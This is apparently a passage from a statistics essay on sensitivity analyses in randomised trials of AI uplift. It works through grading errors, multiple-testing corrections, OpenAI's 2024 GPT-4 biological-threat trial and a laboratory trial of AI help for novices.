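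The effect of grading errors on the risk ratio depends on the kind of error. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people with AI and 400 of 1,000 without it truly succeed, a ratio of 2. If graders miss a fifth of the successes but never pass a failure, they record 640 and 320 successes, and the ratio is still 2. If they catch every success but pass a fifth of the failures, they record 840 and 520, and the ratio falls to 1.6. False passes shrink the ratio most when success is rare. If 6% of people with AI and 2% of those without it truly succeed at a hard task, and graders wrongly pass 5% of the failures, the recorded rates are 10.7% and 6.9%, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.55.

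Scoring errors also make real effects harder to detect. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* examined software that searches patients' records for conversations about the care they want. With perfect scoring, a trial of 2,512 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 points. If scoring had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the difference would have to be almost twice as large for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

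Researchers can estimate a grader's error rates by having experts regrade a sample of the work. These estimates will be uncertain unless the sample is large, so recalculating the effect across a plausible range of error rates is a true sensitivity analysis.

### Graders who can recognise AI-written text

Scoring errors that differ between the groups can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose half of each group deserves to pass a written test. The graders mark the controls correctly but pass one in five of the AI group's failing answers because they are fluent. The recorded pass rates are 60% for the AI group and 50% for the controls, so AI appears to add 10 points. A grader who distrusts AI-written text could instead hide a real effect by marking the AI group too harshly.

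*A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* examines how wrongly classified deaths could affect a result, using the records of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who studied deaths from childbed fever. The data did not come from a randomised trial, and Semmelweis counted all deaths among the mothers, including some from other causes. Mortality differed by 8.0 percentage points between the two periods compared. Correcting for wrongly classified deaths changed this difference markedly only when the error rate differed between the periods, in which case the corrected difference ranged from −8.9 to +1.0 points.

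The usual protection is a grader who doesn't know which group produced the work. In trials for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, a patient's symptoms and history may influence the treating doctor's assessment. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* describes using a central assessor who sees only a video of the bowel. Researchers can send this assessor every case or only the suspected events. The second option is cheaper, but it can correct only the local doctor's false alarms, not the events the doctor missed.

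In an uplift trial, graders may be able to tell from an answer itself whether the participant had AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices working on computer-based biology problems with and without AI. The AI group's answers were about 38 words longer and 22 percentage points more likely to contain step-by-step lists. Zhang and colleagues concluded that many of these answers contained text written by a model. Five of their eight benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, where style cannot sway a grader, but many other uplift studies rely on written plans. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, blinded assessors relied largely on instrument readings, which avoided most of the problem.

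Researchers who need written answers can have an editor put them all into the same format before grading. They can also ask graders to guess which group each answer came from. If the graders are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should calculate how much favouritism would overturn the result. In the example above, graders could produce the whole effect by passing one in five of the failing answers from the AI group.

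A second grader helps to reveal careless marking. The percentage of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading, however, so researchers often report *kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each grader passes half of 100 answers and they agree on 80, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each passes only five answers, with no overlap, they still agree on 90 of the 100, but kappa is slightly below zero. A high kappa can't rule out a shared bias, because two graders who both admire fluent prose will agree.

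When equally qualified, blinded graders disagree, there is real doubt about whose scores to believe, so it is worth repeating the analysis with each grader's scores. If one grader knew the group assignments, everyone would believe the blinded grader, so the comparison would fail Morris and colleagues' third question, whether there would be real doubt about which result to believe.

### Moving the pass mark

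Many trials turn a score into a pass or a fail. In the course trial from the section on missing data, course members averaged 54 points and controls 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If everyone had taken the test and the scores followed a bell curve, the effect would look quite different at different pass marks:

| Pass mark | Course members who pass | Controls who pass | Difference (points) | Risk ratio |
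|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65.5% | 50.0% | 15.5 | 1.3 |
| 65 | 13.6% | 6.7% | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 5.5% | 2.3% | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The course adds 4 points to the average in every row. A higher pass mark makes the difference smaller and the ratio larger, so a team that chose the mark after seeing the scores could make the course look more or less impressive.

If a pass mark is somebody's estimate of the skill a task requires, nearby marks are reasonable alternatives for testing the same estimand. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* gives a similar example, in which researchers could count patients as taking their medicine if they swallowed 80%, 85% or 90% of their pills. But if the law requires 70 points for a licence, the mark is not in doubt, and using 65 would change the estimand.

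After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one laboratory task to a fifth of its original value, because the materials they had provided made the original unrealistic. They did so before unblinding, so they could not choose a value that favoured one group. Also reporting the result at the original threshold would let readers see whether the change affected it.

### Choices in the statistical model

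A *covariate* is a recorded characteristic, such as an entry-test score, that may help to predict the outcome. Adjusting for a predictive covariate makes the estimate more precise. If entry and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Randomisation protects both the adjusted and the unadjusted estimates from bias, so comparing them doesn't test a doubtful assumption. However, the relationship between the covariate and the outcome may be uncertain. For example, an extra point on the entry test may not predict the same difference in final score at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The researchers should name the covariates in advance, because a team with ten candidates could otherwise pick the set that gives the answer it prefers.

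Adjusting an odds ratio can also change what it measures. Suppose half the participants are beginners, of whom 20% pass without AI and 50% with it. The other half are experienced, and 80% of them pass without AI and 94% with it. AI multiplies the odds of passing by about 4 in each half, so the odds ratio adjusted for experience is about 4. For everyone together, the pass rates are 50% and 72%, which gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 2.6. Both ratios are correct, but the first measures the effect among people with the same level of experience, and the second measures it across all participants.

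A few extreme values can dominate an average, especially an average time. Suppose nine people with AI finish a task in 20 minutes and the tenth takes 200, while ten controls take 30 minutes each. The AI group averages 38 minutes, 8 more than the controls. Without the slow participant, it averages 20 minutes, 10 fewer than the controls. If the researchers suspect that this person left the timer running, the measurement is in doubt and it makes sense to report both results. If the 200 minutes were real, dropping them would hide how slow work with AI can be. Comparing medians instead, 20 minutes against 30, describes a typical participant. This is a supplementary analysis because it changes the summary measure.

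Researchers sometimes treat people as outliers because of their measurements at the start of a trial. The tutorial describes a trial of nurse-led self-help for 218 patients in hospital with angina (chest pain from heart disease). The researchers first found no significant effect on depression, but they found one after excluding the patients who had been most depressed at the start. The second result therefore applies only to the subgroup that remained.

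Hong and colleagues had planned to use a z-test, which relies on an approximation that works poorly when few people succeed. Before unblinding, they replaced it with *Fisher's exact test*, which takes the total number of successes as fixed and calculates how often chance would divide them this unevenly between the groups. For the trial's main result, 4 successes with AI and 5 without, the one-sided p-value was 0.76. The z-test would have given about 0.64, which leads to the same conclusion. This agreement doesn't strengthen the result, because readers would have dismissed the z-test if the two had differed. The choice between two exact tests is less clear. *Barnard's test* doesn't fix the total number of successes, and it often detects differences that Fisher's test misses.

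When one person completes many tasks, their answers are not independent. Suppose 20 people, half of them with AI, answer 50 questions each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.2. With each person treated as a cluster, the formula from the previous section gives 1 + 0.2 × 49 = 10.8, so the 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 93 from separate people. Treating the answers as independent would make the standard error less than a third of its proper size.

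Statisticians can reasonably differ over how to allow for the repetition. One method gives each person their own level of ability in the model (a *random effect*). Another keeps a simpler model and corrects the standard errors for clustering. When Zhang and colleagues compared the wording of answers, they used random effects for both people and questions, and planned to switch to corrected standard errors if they could not fit the model. Ten of their 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI. This removes differences in ability from the comparison, but ten people are too few to show how much AI's benefit varies between people.

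### Prior beliefs in a Bayesian analysis

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the researchers think about the effect before seeing the results. Combining the prior with the data gives an updated distribution, the *posterior*. When the prior and the estimate both follow bell curves, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance.

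The course trial estimated an effect of 4.0 points with a standard error of 1.5. A sceptic might use a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The weights are 1/1.5² = 0.44 for the data and 1/2² = 0.25 for the prior, so the posterior average is 4.0 × 0.44/0.69 = 2.6 points. Someone with little idea of the effect might use a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a posterior average of 3.9 points.

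| Standard error of the trial | Prior standard deviation | Posterior average | Probability that the course helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 (vague) | 3.9 points | over 99% |
| 1.5 | 2 (sceptical) | 2.6 points | 98% |
| 6 | 10 (vague) | 2.9 points | 72% |
| 6 | 2 (sceptical) | 0.4 points | 58% |

In the lower rows, the trial is a sixteenth of the size, and the prior largely determines the answer. The trial's data cannot settle which prior is right, so researchers should report results under several. Hong and colleagues chose *weakly informative* priors, which rule out only extreme values. A sceptical prior pulls the estimate of a dangerous effect towards zero, so a safety team should also use a prior that gives large effects a reasonable probability.

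### Testing many outcomes

If a treatment does nothing and researchers test one outcome at the 0.05 level, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The simplest remedy is to name one primary outcome in advance. If several outcomes matter equally, a *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so five tests would each need a p-value below 0.01. This is stricter than necessary when the outcomes tend to rise and fall together. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method, which Zhang and colleagues used for their comparisons of wording, instead limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank / the number of tests. That result and all those before it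 count as significant. If five p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.20, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but the first four are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

The same data can therefore give one finding or four. Researchers have to choose the rule before they see the results. Otherwise, a company could pick the lenient rule to make a new product look effective or the strict one to make its AI look safe. Hong and colleagues did not correct their secondary outcomes, reasoning that each reflected a different laboratory skill. This did not affect the results for everyone randomised, because none of those outcomes reached even the uncorrected threshold.

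*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. To keep the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial would need about 70% more participants than at the conventional 0.05. The stricter threshold suits a claim that AI makes programmers faster, but in a safety trial of fixed size it raises the risk of missing a real danger.

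### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

These choices were debated publicly in early 2024. On 31 January, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported what was then the largest human trial of whether AI helps people find information about biological threats. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The trial randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts assigned to GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

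Every participant completed five written tasks. Blinded experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it. With GPT-4, accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher among expert participants and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher among expert participants and 0.41 points higher among students. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences was statistically significant.

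That statement depended on how OpenAI ran the tests. It compared the groups on every outcome, for each task and for experts and students separately, and applied a Bonferroni correction. Five outcomes, five tasks and two sets of people make 50 comparisons. If the correction covered them all, a p-value had to be below 0.001 for a difference to count as significant. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested.

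| Choice of analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate t-tests with a Bonferroni correction | Nothing significant |
| Mann–Whitney tests, which compare ranks and so resist outliers | Nothing significant |
| Total accuracy alone, with no correction | Significant |
| Number of answers scoring at least 8, or at least 7 | Higher among experts with GPT-4, but not significant |
| Number of answers scoring at least 9, or all 10 | Too few in four of the five tasks for a useful comparison |

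Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI had used the wrong analysis. He said a Bonferroni correction is for researchers who search through many outcomes without a clear hypothesis, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He called the 8-point cut-off arbitrary and noted that using such thresholds loses information. He also pointed out that on one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the cut-off, compared with 1 of the 25 without it.

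Marcus was right that correcting for 50 comparisons is a poor way to answer one question. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test at the 0.05 level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the corrected level of 0.001, the difference has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. But OpenAI's report did not name total accuracy as the primary outcome, and choosing it after seeing the results would raise the same suspicion as choosing the correction.

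Marcus's other evidence is weaker. The comparison of 4 experts with 1 is the most striking of several, and Fisher's test gives it a one-sided p-value of 0.17. Marcus also observed that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this with tossing five tails in a row, a 1-in-32 chance. That calculation assumes the five results are independent, but the same 50 experts did every task. If chance had put more of the stronger experts in the GPT-4 group, they could have raised its scores on all five.

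OpenAI noticed that answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer, and suggested that the gain in completeness might reflect how much people wrote down rather than how much they had found. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, and so could score about the same as someone who found nothing. OpenAI's reason was that failing a basic step would prevent later success. Giving credit for every correct step would measure knowledge instead of the chance of success, so it would be a supplementary analysis.

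OpenAI wrote that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, while in a safety test a false negative may be far more harmful. Its strict correction seems at odds with this concern, because it makes false negatives more likely. The fairest reading of the trial is that GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat, and that nobody had decided beforehand how much help would matter.

Later studies have tested stronger models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials of Claude models in 2025 found notable uplift in planning tasks, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. In their own study, published in February 2026, novices had access to several models at once and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Zhang and colleagues described people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose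 from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, published the same month, found no significant effect, and bad advice from the models may help explain why. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the trial's transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate.

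## Why should the analyses be standardised?

OpenAI and Marcus drew different conclusions from the same 100 participants, partly because nobody had settled beforehand which comparison would decide the question. Sensitivity analyses leave researchers just as much freedom, because a team that chooses them after seeing the data can choose ones that are certain to agree with its main result. In the training-course example, a team that knew each group had lost ten people could count them all as failures and then all as passes, knowing that the difference between the groups would be the same both times. Another team might run ten sensitivity analyses, find that four contradict the main result, and publish only the other six. Either team could do this without being dishonest, because people look harder for faults, and usually find some, in an analysis that contradicts their result.

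*Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* describes a prominent article that used six-month results to report that celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, caused less major bleeding than similar painkillers. The protocol had specified one-year results, and when regulators analysed those, they could not confirm the benefit. They could check because the FDA routinely obtains each patient's data and repeats a company's analyses before approving a drug. Trials that academics run for their own purposes rarely get such a check.

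If the analyses were standardised, researchers in a field would run an agreed minimum set in the same way in every trial, and would commit to it before anyone saw results by group.

### How often trials report sensitivity analyses

*A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* surveyed the January 2012 issues of five medical and five health economics journals. In the medical journals, 13 of the 64 papers that used statistics (20%) reported a sensitivity analysis, as did 22 of 71 (31%) in the health economics journals. Only 3 of the 18 randomised trials reported one. The survey used the tutorial's broad definition of a sensitivity analysis, so even fewer papers probably tested an assumption behind their main analysis.

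Reporting has improved, at least for missing data. *Handling missing data in RCTs; a review of the top medical journals* (Bell, Fiero and colleagues, 2014) compared trials from late 2013 with similar trials from 2001. Among trials with missing outcomes, the share that reported a sensitivity analysis for missing data rose from 21% to 37%. But only 10 of the 27 sensitivity analyses in the later group made a weaker assumption than the main analysis. In six trials, the main analysis assumed that outcomes were missing at random, and the sensitivity analysis made the less plausible assumption that they were missing completely at random. If the two analyses had disagreed, readers would have had no reason to prefer the sensitivity analysis.

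Trials rarely use methods that allow for outcomes missing not at random. Tan and colleagues drew their sample from 1,267 eligible trials in two leading journals, and 16 of the 1,267 used delta adjustment, reference-based imputation or a similar method.

Some trials already include many extra analyses. *A review of the statistical analysis of randomised controlled trials* (Ooms, Waldron and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 trials that one Oxford research unit had analysed and published since 2014. Every trial included at least one further analysis of its primary outcome. The median was six, and one trial had 38.

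| Further analysis of the primary outcome | Trials (of 26) | Does it test an assumption behind the main estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Different set of participants, such as those who followed the protocol | 20 | Usually not, because it changes the estimand |
| Subgroups | 18 | No, because it changes the people |
| More covariates | 10 | Only if the choice of covariates is in doubt |
| Fewer covariates, or none | 9 | Only if the choice of covariates is in doubt |
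| Complier average causal effect | 9 | No, because it changes the estimand |
| Different approach to missing data | 9 | Yes, if the new assumption is plausible |

In 24 of the 26 trials, the main analysis left out people with missing outcomes. The most common extra analyses did little to test that choice.

Authors also mislabel their analyses. Cro and colleagues reviewed 255 trials from 2020 and found 112 that estimated at least one additional effect by handling intercurrent events differently. In 63 of these, the authors called the additional analysis a sensitivity analysis, although it answered a different question.

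### What authors do when the analyses disagree

The best evidence on disagreements between sensitivity and main analyses comes from non-randomised research. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the agreement between sensitivity and primary analyses in observational studies*, reviewed 256 studies that used routine health records to estimate the effects of drugs. Of the 131 that reported their sensitivity analyses clearly, 71 had at least one that differed significantly from the main analysis. Effect sizes differed by 24% on average. Nine of the 71 studies discussed what the inconsistency might mean. The other 62 either reported that it made no difference or did not mention it.

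*Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* reviewed trials that compare treated patients with people from outside the trial, such as patients in old records. Only 32 of these trials (17.8%) ran a sensitivity analysis on the primary outcome. Eight of the 32 got a result inconsistent with the main analysis, and two of those eight discussed why.

Disagreements should be less common in randomised trials, because researchers don't have to use statistical adjustment to make the groups comparable. Some of the inconsistencies Xu and colleagues counted may also be harmless. Of the 145 inconsistent analyses, 59 used different definitions, which can change the question being studied. But authors can explain in a sentence why they think a discrepancy is harmless, and most did not.

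Xu and colleagues also found, unsurprisingly, that studies with three or more sensitivity analyses were more likely to report an inconsistency. This gives researchers a bad incentive, because a team that runs one sensitivity analysis will usually look more certain than a team that runs six. An agreed minimum set of analyses would remove that advantage.

### What happens when several analysts get the same data

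*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a project led by the psychologist Balazs Aczel, tested how much analysts' choices matter. The project sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and picked one claim from each. At least five analysts independently reanalysed each claim. They received the same dataset and the same question, but were free to choose a method. Other researchers assessed whether the methods were appropriate. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*.

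The project measured effects in *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. A reanalysis matched the original if the two effects were within 0.05 of each other. In the course trial, where the standard deviation is 10 points and the estimated effect is 4.0, a reanalysis would match if its estimate fell between 3.5 and 4.5 points. Only 34% of the project's reanalyses matched. With a margin four times as wide, equivalent to 2.0 to 6.0 points in the course trial, 57% did.

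The analysts' conclusions agreed more often than their estimates. In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original authors. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction.

Which figure matters more depends on how people will use the result. Someone who only wants to know whether a course helps can be somewhat reassured by the 74%. A developer that would add safeguards if AI raised the pass rate by 15 points needs to know the size of the effect, so the 34% and 57% are more relevant.

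These percentages probably exaggerate the problem for a well-planned randomised trial. The project covered a range of study designs, and an analyst working without randomisation has to decide which differences between people to adjust for. The research question given to the analysts may also have been loose enough to allow several estimands. If so, some of them disagreed because they were estimating different things, and a precise estimand would have brought their answers closer together. Published results may also be unusually favourable, since journals prefer clear findings. Even so, competent people with the same data often got noticeably different numbers, and a reader who sees only one number cannot tell how different the others would have been.

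### What a fixed set of analyses offers

First, researchers cannot tailor a fixed set of analyses to their results. Analysis plans are meant to prevent tailoring, but many fail to. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* (Cro, Forbes and colleagues, 2020) compared 89 trials in leading medical journals with their public plans. In 54 of them (61%), the published analysis departed from the plan in at least one unexplained way. The most common discrepancies were in the statistical model (31 trials) and the choice of whom to include (28 trials).

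Some of these teams had changed a method they had specified. Others had written a plan vague enough to leave choices for later, for example by promising multiple imputation without saying which variables the model would use. A team with such a plan could try several models, report the most flattering result, and still claim to have followed the plan. The review does not show that any team did this, but readers can't rule it out, because only 41 of the 89 plans were dated before recruitment began and few trials recorded whether the statistician was still blinded when the team settled the plan.

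Standardised analyses also let readers compare trials. Without them, two uplift trials with identical results could appear to conflict. Suppose each trial assigns 100 people to AI and 100 to a control group. All the controls finish, and 50 pass. In the AI group, 20 people leave, and 48 of the remaining 80 pass. One team counts the leavers as failures and reports pass rates of 48% with AI and 50% without, so AI seems to lower performance by 2 percentage points. The other team excludes the leavers and reports 60% and 50%, so AI seems to raise performance by 10 points. If both teams had to report both analyses, readers would see that the results were identical. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes the same problem across many studies, where policymakers cannot combine findings because the definitions, outcomes and analyses differ.

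Finally, an agreed list makes omissions visible. When each team chooses its own analyses, a reader cannot tell whether one has been left out. If the field expects seven and a report gives six, a reviewer can ask about the missing one. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT checklist, suggests a suitable layout. Each row of a table gives an analysis, its assumptions, its estimate and the estimate's precision, with the main analysis alongside.

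### A few targeted analyses or every defensible one?

Researchers who accept the need for a standard still disagree about what it should contain. Morris and colleagues favour running a handful of analyses, each testing a named assumption. They expect their three questions to reduce the number of analyses that trials run and report.

One of their examples is Copers, a trial of a course for people with long-lasting pain. The outcome is the average of three answers, each scored out of 10, and a high score is meant to be bad on all three. The researchers worried that some people would read the second and third questions the wrong way round. They therefore planned a second analysis that would reverse any answer of 8 or more to those two questions if the person scored 2 or less on the first. Someone who answered 1, 9 and 9 would average 6.3 in the main analysis and 1 in the second. Any difference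 between the two analyses' results would come from reversing these answers.

A targeted analysis is easy to interpret, but it can only test a weakness that somebody has thought of. A team that chooses which assumptions to test can also leave out the one that worries it most.

The alternative is a *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers list every defensible option at each step and run all the combinations. A *specification curve* plots the resulting estimates in order of size, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. Each added decision multiplies the number of analyses, so six decisions with three options each make 3⁶ = 729 analyses.

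*Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance* used this approach to study whether reminders of money troubles affect the attention of poor and rich people differently. The researchers ran their main analysis and 79 others, with various measures of wealth and attention. In 63 of the 79, the effect appeared to be smaller than 0.14 standard deviations, the smallest the study could realistically detect. Another 14 were inconclusive, and two found evidence of an effect. A team free to choose its analysis could have published either of those two as its main finding. Showing all 80 on one chart lets readers see how unusual those two results are.

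A multiverse can also show which decisions influence the results most. *From narratives to numbers and back*, a paper about research on living with diabetes, recommends the method partly because researchers can then concentrate on getting those decisions right.

Counting how many analyses support an effect can be misleading. In the course trial, 20 of the 100 course members missed the final test. Suppose the team tries four ways of grouping people by age, four ways of recording their previous experience and two similar regression models. That makes 32 analyses, all of which assume that the absent scores are missing at random. If age and experience hardly predict the score, all 32 will give a significant effect of about 4 points. The team then adds one analysis with a delta of −10, which gives an effect of 2 points that is not significant. The team can now report that 32 of 33 analyses (97%)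 support the course.

Now suppose the team combines the delta with every other option, giving 64 analyses. The share that are significant falls from 97% to 50%, although the data and the two assumptions about absent people have not changed. This share depends on how the team built its list, so it is not the probability that the course works. Morris and colleagues' warning about running the same analysis twice applies even more strongly to running it 32 times.

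Some software produces near-duplicates automatically. *RobustiPy* describes a program that can average the answers to survey questions in every possible combination. Seven questions about feeling morally impure give 2⁷ − 1 = 127 versions of one outcome, and four questions about networking give 15. Most versions share questions with many others, so they will tend to agree. The paper applies the program to the published data from an influential experiment, and the curve appears to support the experiment's hypothesis. But Data Colada, a blog that examines research data, had raised the suspicion that somebody had altered the data, and the journal had retracted the study.

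Running more analyses on the same data cannot reveal a fault in the data or a coding error that affects every analysis. In fields that require authors to share data and code, about a quarter of articles contain a non-trivial coding error, according to figures cited in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

For a randomised trial with a clear estimand, a short list of targeted analyses is a better minimum than a multiverse. Randomisation settles many of the decisions that a multiverse explores, and the few that remain, such as what to assume about missing participants, should be examined separately. A multiverse is more useful when researchers have many ways to measure something and little reason to prefer one. They should group the results by assumption and report the range in each group, without counting how many were significant. The two approaches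 can also overlap. For example, a grid of deltas, with one delta for each trial arm, is a small multiverse in which each step is a specific change in the assumptions about missing participants.

### A poor standard: the fragility index

A widely accepted method can still be a poor one. The *fragility index*, which clinical researchers popularised in 2014, has much of what a standard needs. It is a single number, anyone can calculate it from a published table, and it leaves researchers little choice in how to calculate it. It applies to a statistically significant result with a yes-or-no outcome. In the group with fewer successes, the researcher changes one failure to a success, recalculates the p-value with Fisher's exact test, and repeats this until it reaches 0.05. The index is the number of people whose outcomes were changed.

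In the e-cigarette trial, 35 of 484 people in the kit group and 20 of 488 in the other group had stopped smoking, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.04. If one more person in the second group had quit, the p-value would be just over 0.05, so the fragility index is 1. This shows readers how few people can separate a significant result from an insignificant one.

Critics object that the index mostly repeats what the p-value and the confidence interval have already told us. When the groups are about the same size,

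fragility index ≈ people in each group × lower end of the 95% interval for the risk difference.

Before adjusting for hospital, the lower end of the smoking trial's interval is about 0.23 percentage points, and 0.0023 × 488 is about 1. Any trial whose interval only just excludes zero will have a low index, however well the researchers ran it.

The index also depends on the size of the trial and on how common success is. With 400 people in each group and a p-value of 0.01, the index is about 9 in a trial where about half the participants succeed and about 2 in a trial where about 2% succeed. The evidence against chance is equally strong in both trials, but a reader who ranked them by the index would trust the first far more.

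A more basic objection is that the index does not test any assumption. Researchers calculate it by changing recorded failures into successes, without considering whether the records might be wrong. Supporters suggest comparing the index with the number of people lost to follow-up, which at least takes account of people whose outcomes are unknown. In the smoking trial, 304 people did not report whether they smoked, so the result looks extremely fragile. But that comparison ignores how likely those people are to have stopped smoking, and how evenly the quitters among them would be divided between the groups. Pope and colleagues' tipping point expresses the threshold as the odds that a dropout has quit, which readers can judge from experience. If a field made the fragility index its required analysis, every trial would report a comparable number, but readers would still not know whether the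 assumption about dropouts mattered.

### Would fixed rules encourage box-ticking?

A researcher might object that compulsory analyses will become a formality. If a rule only required teams to "report a sensitivity analysis for missing data", they could comply with little effort by running one more analysis in their statistical software. Bell and colleagues' review supports this worry, because all 27 trials would have satisfied such a rule, including the 17 in which the analysis did not clearly weaken the main assumption.

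A rule that asks for a judgement is harder to follow mechanically. It could require the team to name the assumption, find the value at which the conclusion changes, and explain why the true value probably lies on one side of that value. A careless team could still write a poor explanation, but readers could see it and disagree. The standard would specify which assumptions every team must examine and how to report the results. Each team would decide which values are plausible for its own participants, since a delta that suits hospital patients may be implausible for students.

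Detailed planning seems to help. Cro and colleagues compared trials with their plans and found an unexplained discrepancy in 48% of those with a separate statistical analysis plan and 74% of those without one. Careful teams may be more likely to write such a plan, which could explain some of the difference. But 48% is still high, which suggests that someone needs to check the published article against the plan.

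Rigid rules can also force a team to run an analysis that makes no sense for its trial, such as a tipping-point analysis for dropouts when nobody dropped out. Teams should therefore be allowed to depart from the standard if they say so and give a reason, preferably while they are still blinded. At present they seldom tell readers about changes. Cro and colleagues found 29 trials that explained a change, but only two did so in the published article, and the rest did so in a later version of the plan. Teams should also be free to add unforeseen analyses if they label them as additions.

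A standard can also keep requiring an analysis after statisticians have shown that it is misleading. Last observation carried forward was once a routine way to fill in missing results, and a standard written at the time might have required it. Whoever maintains a standard has to be willing to remove such an analysis, even though older and newer trials will then be harder to compare.

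## How robust are the results of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices?

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a good AI study on which to try these methods. Its analysis plan drew on E9(R1), and the paper gives enough counts for a reader to redo the main comparisons under other assumptions. The trial found that AI had no significant effect on the main outcome. Such a result might persuade a developer or a government that a danger is small. The finding holds under most of the changes a critic could propose, but it is based on only nine successful participants.

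### The trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, recruited the 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked without guidance on a warm-up exercise and four further tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025. Three of the four were core tasks that stand in for the main stages of making a virus. The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The controls worked in a separate space, on laptops and a network that blocked AI tools.

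The primary estimand was the difference between the groups in the proportion of people who completed all three core tasks. Success at each of the four tasks was a secondary outcome. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests to check only whether the AI group did better.

| Outcome | AI group (77) | Controls (76) | Difference (points) | 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 4 | 5 | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 | 0.76 |
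| Cell culture (first core task) | 53 | 42 | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 | 0.059 |
| Second core task | 12 | 14 | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 | 0.75 |
| Third core task | 14 | 9 | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 | 0.19 |
| Final task | 8 | 5 | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 | 0.29 |

### What nine successes can rule out

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference with about 75 people in each group. Only about 6% of participants completed the tasks.

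When success is rare, the precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of successes. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65,

and nearly all of that comes from the 1/4 and the 1/5. The 95% interval therefore extends from the estimate of 0.79 by a factor of about 3.6 in each direction, which gives 0.22 to 2.8. The more accurate method in the paper gives 0.24 to 2.62.

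The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a doubling of the odds of success. The co-author who wrote for METR gave 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift that a future trial might find, and that is well outside this trial's interval of −9.9 to 6.9. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would take about 315 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

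### If the people who left had succeeded

Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 controls left early or attended fewer than 35 sessions. None of them completed the core tasks, and the main analysis counts them all as failures. The paper does not test that assumption directly, but its published counts allow such a test. Except where attributed to the paper, the calculations in the rest of this section are new and apply Fisher's exact test to those counts.

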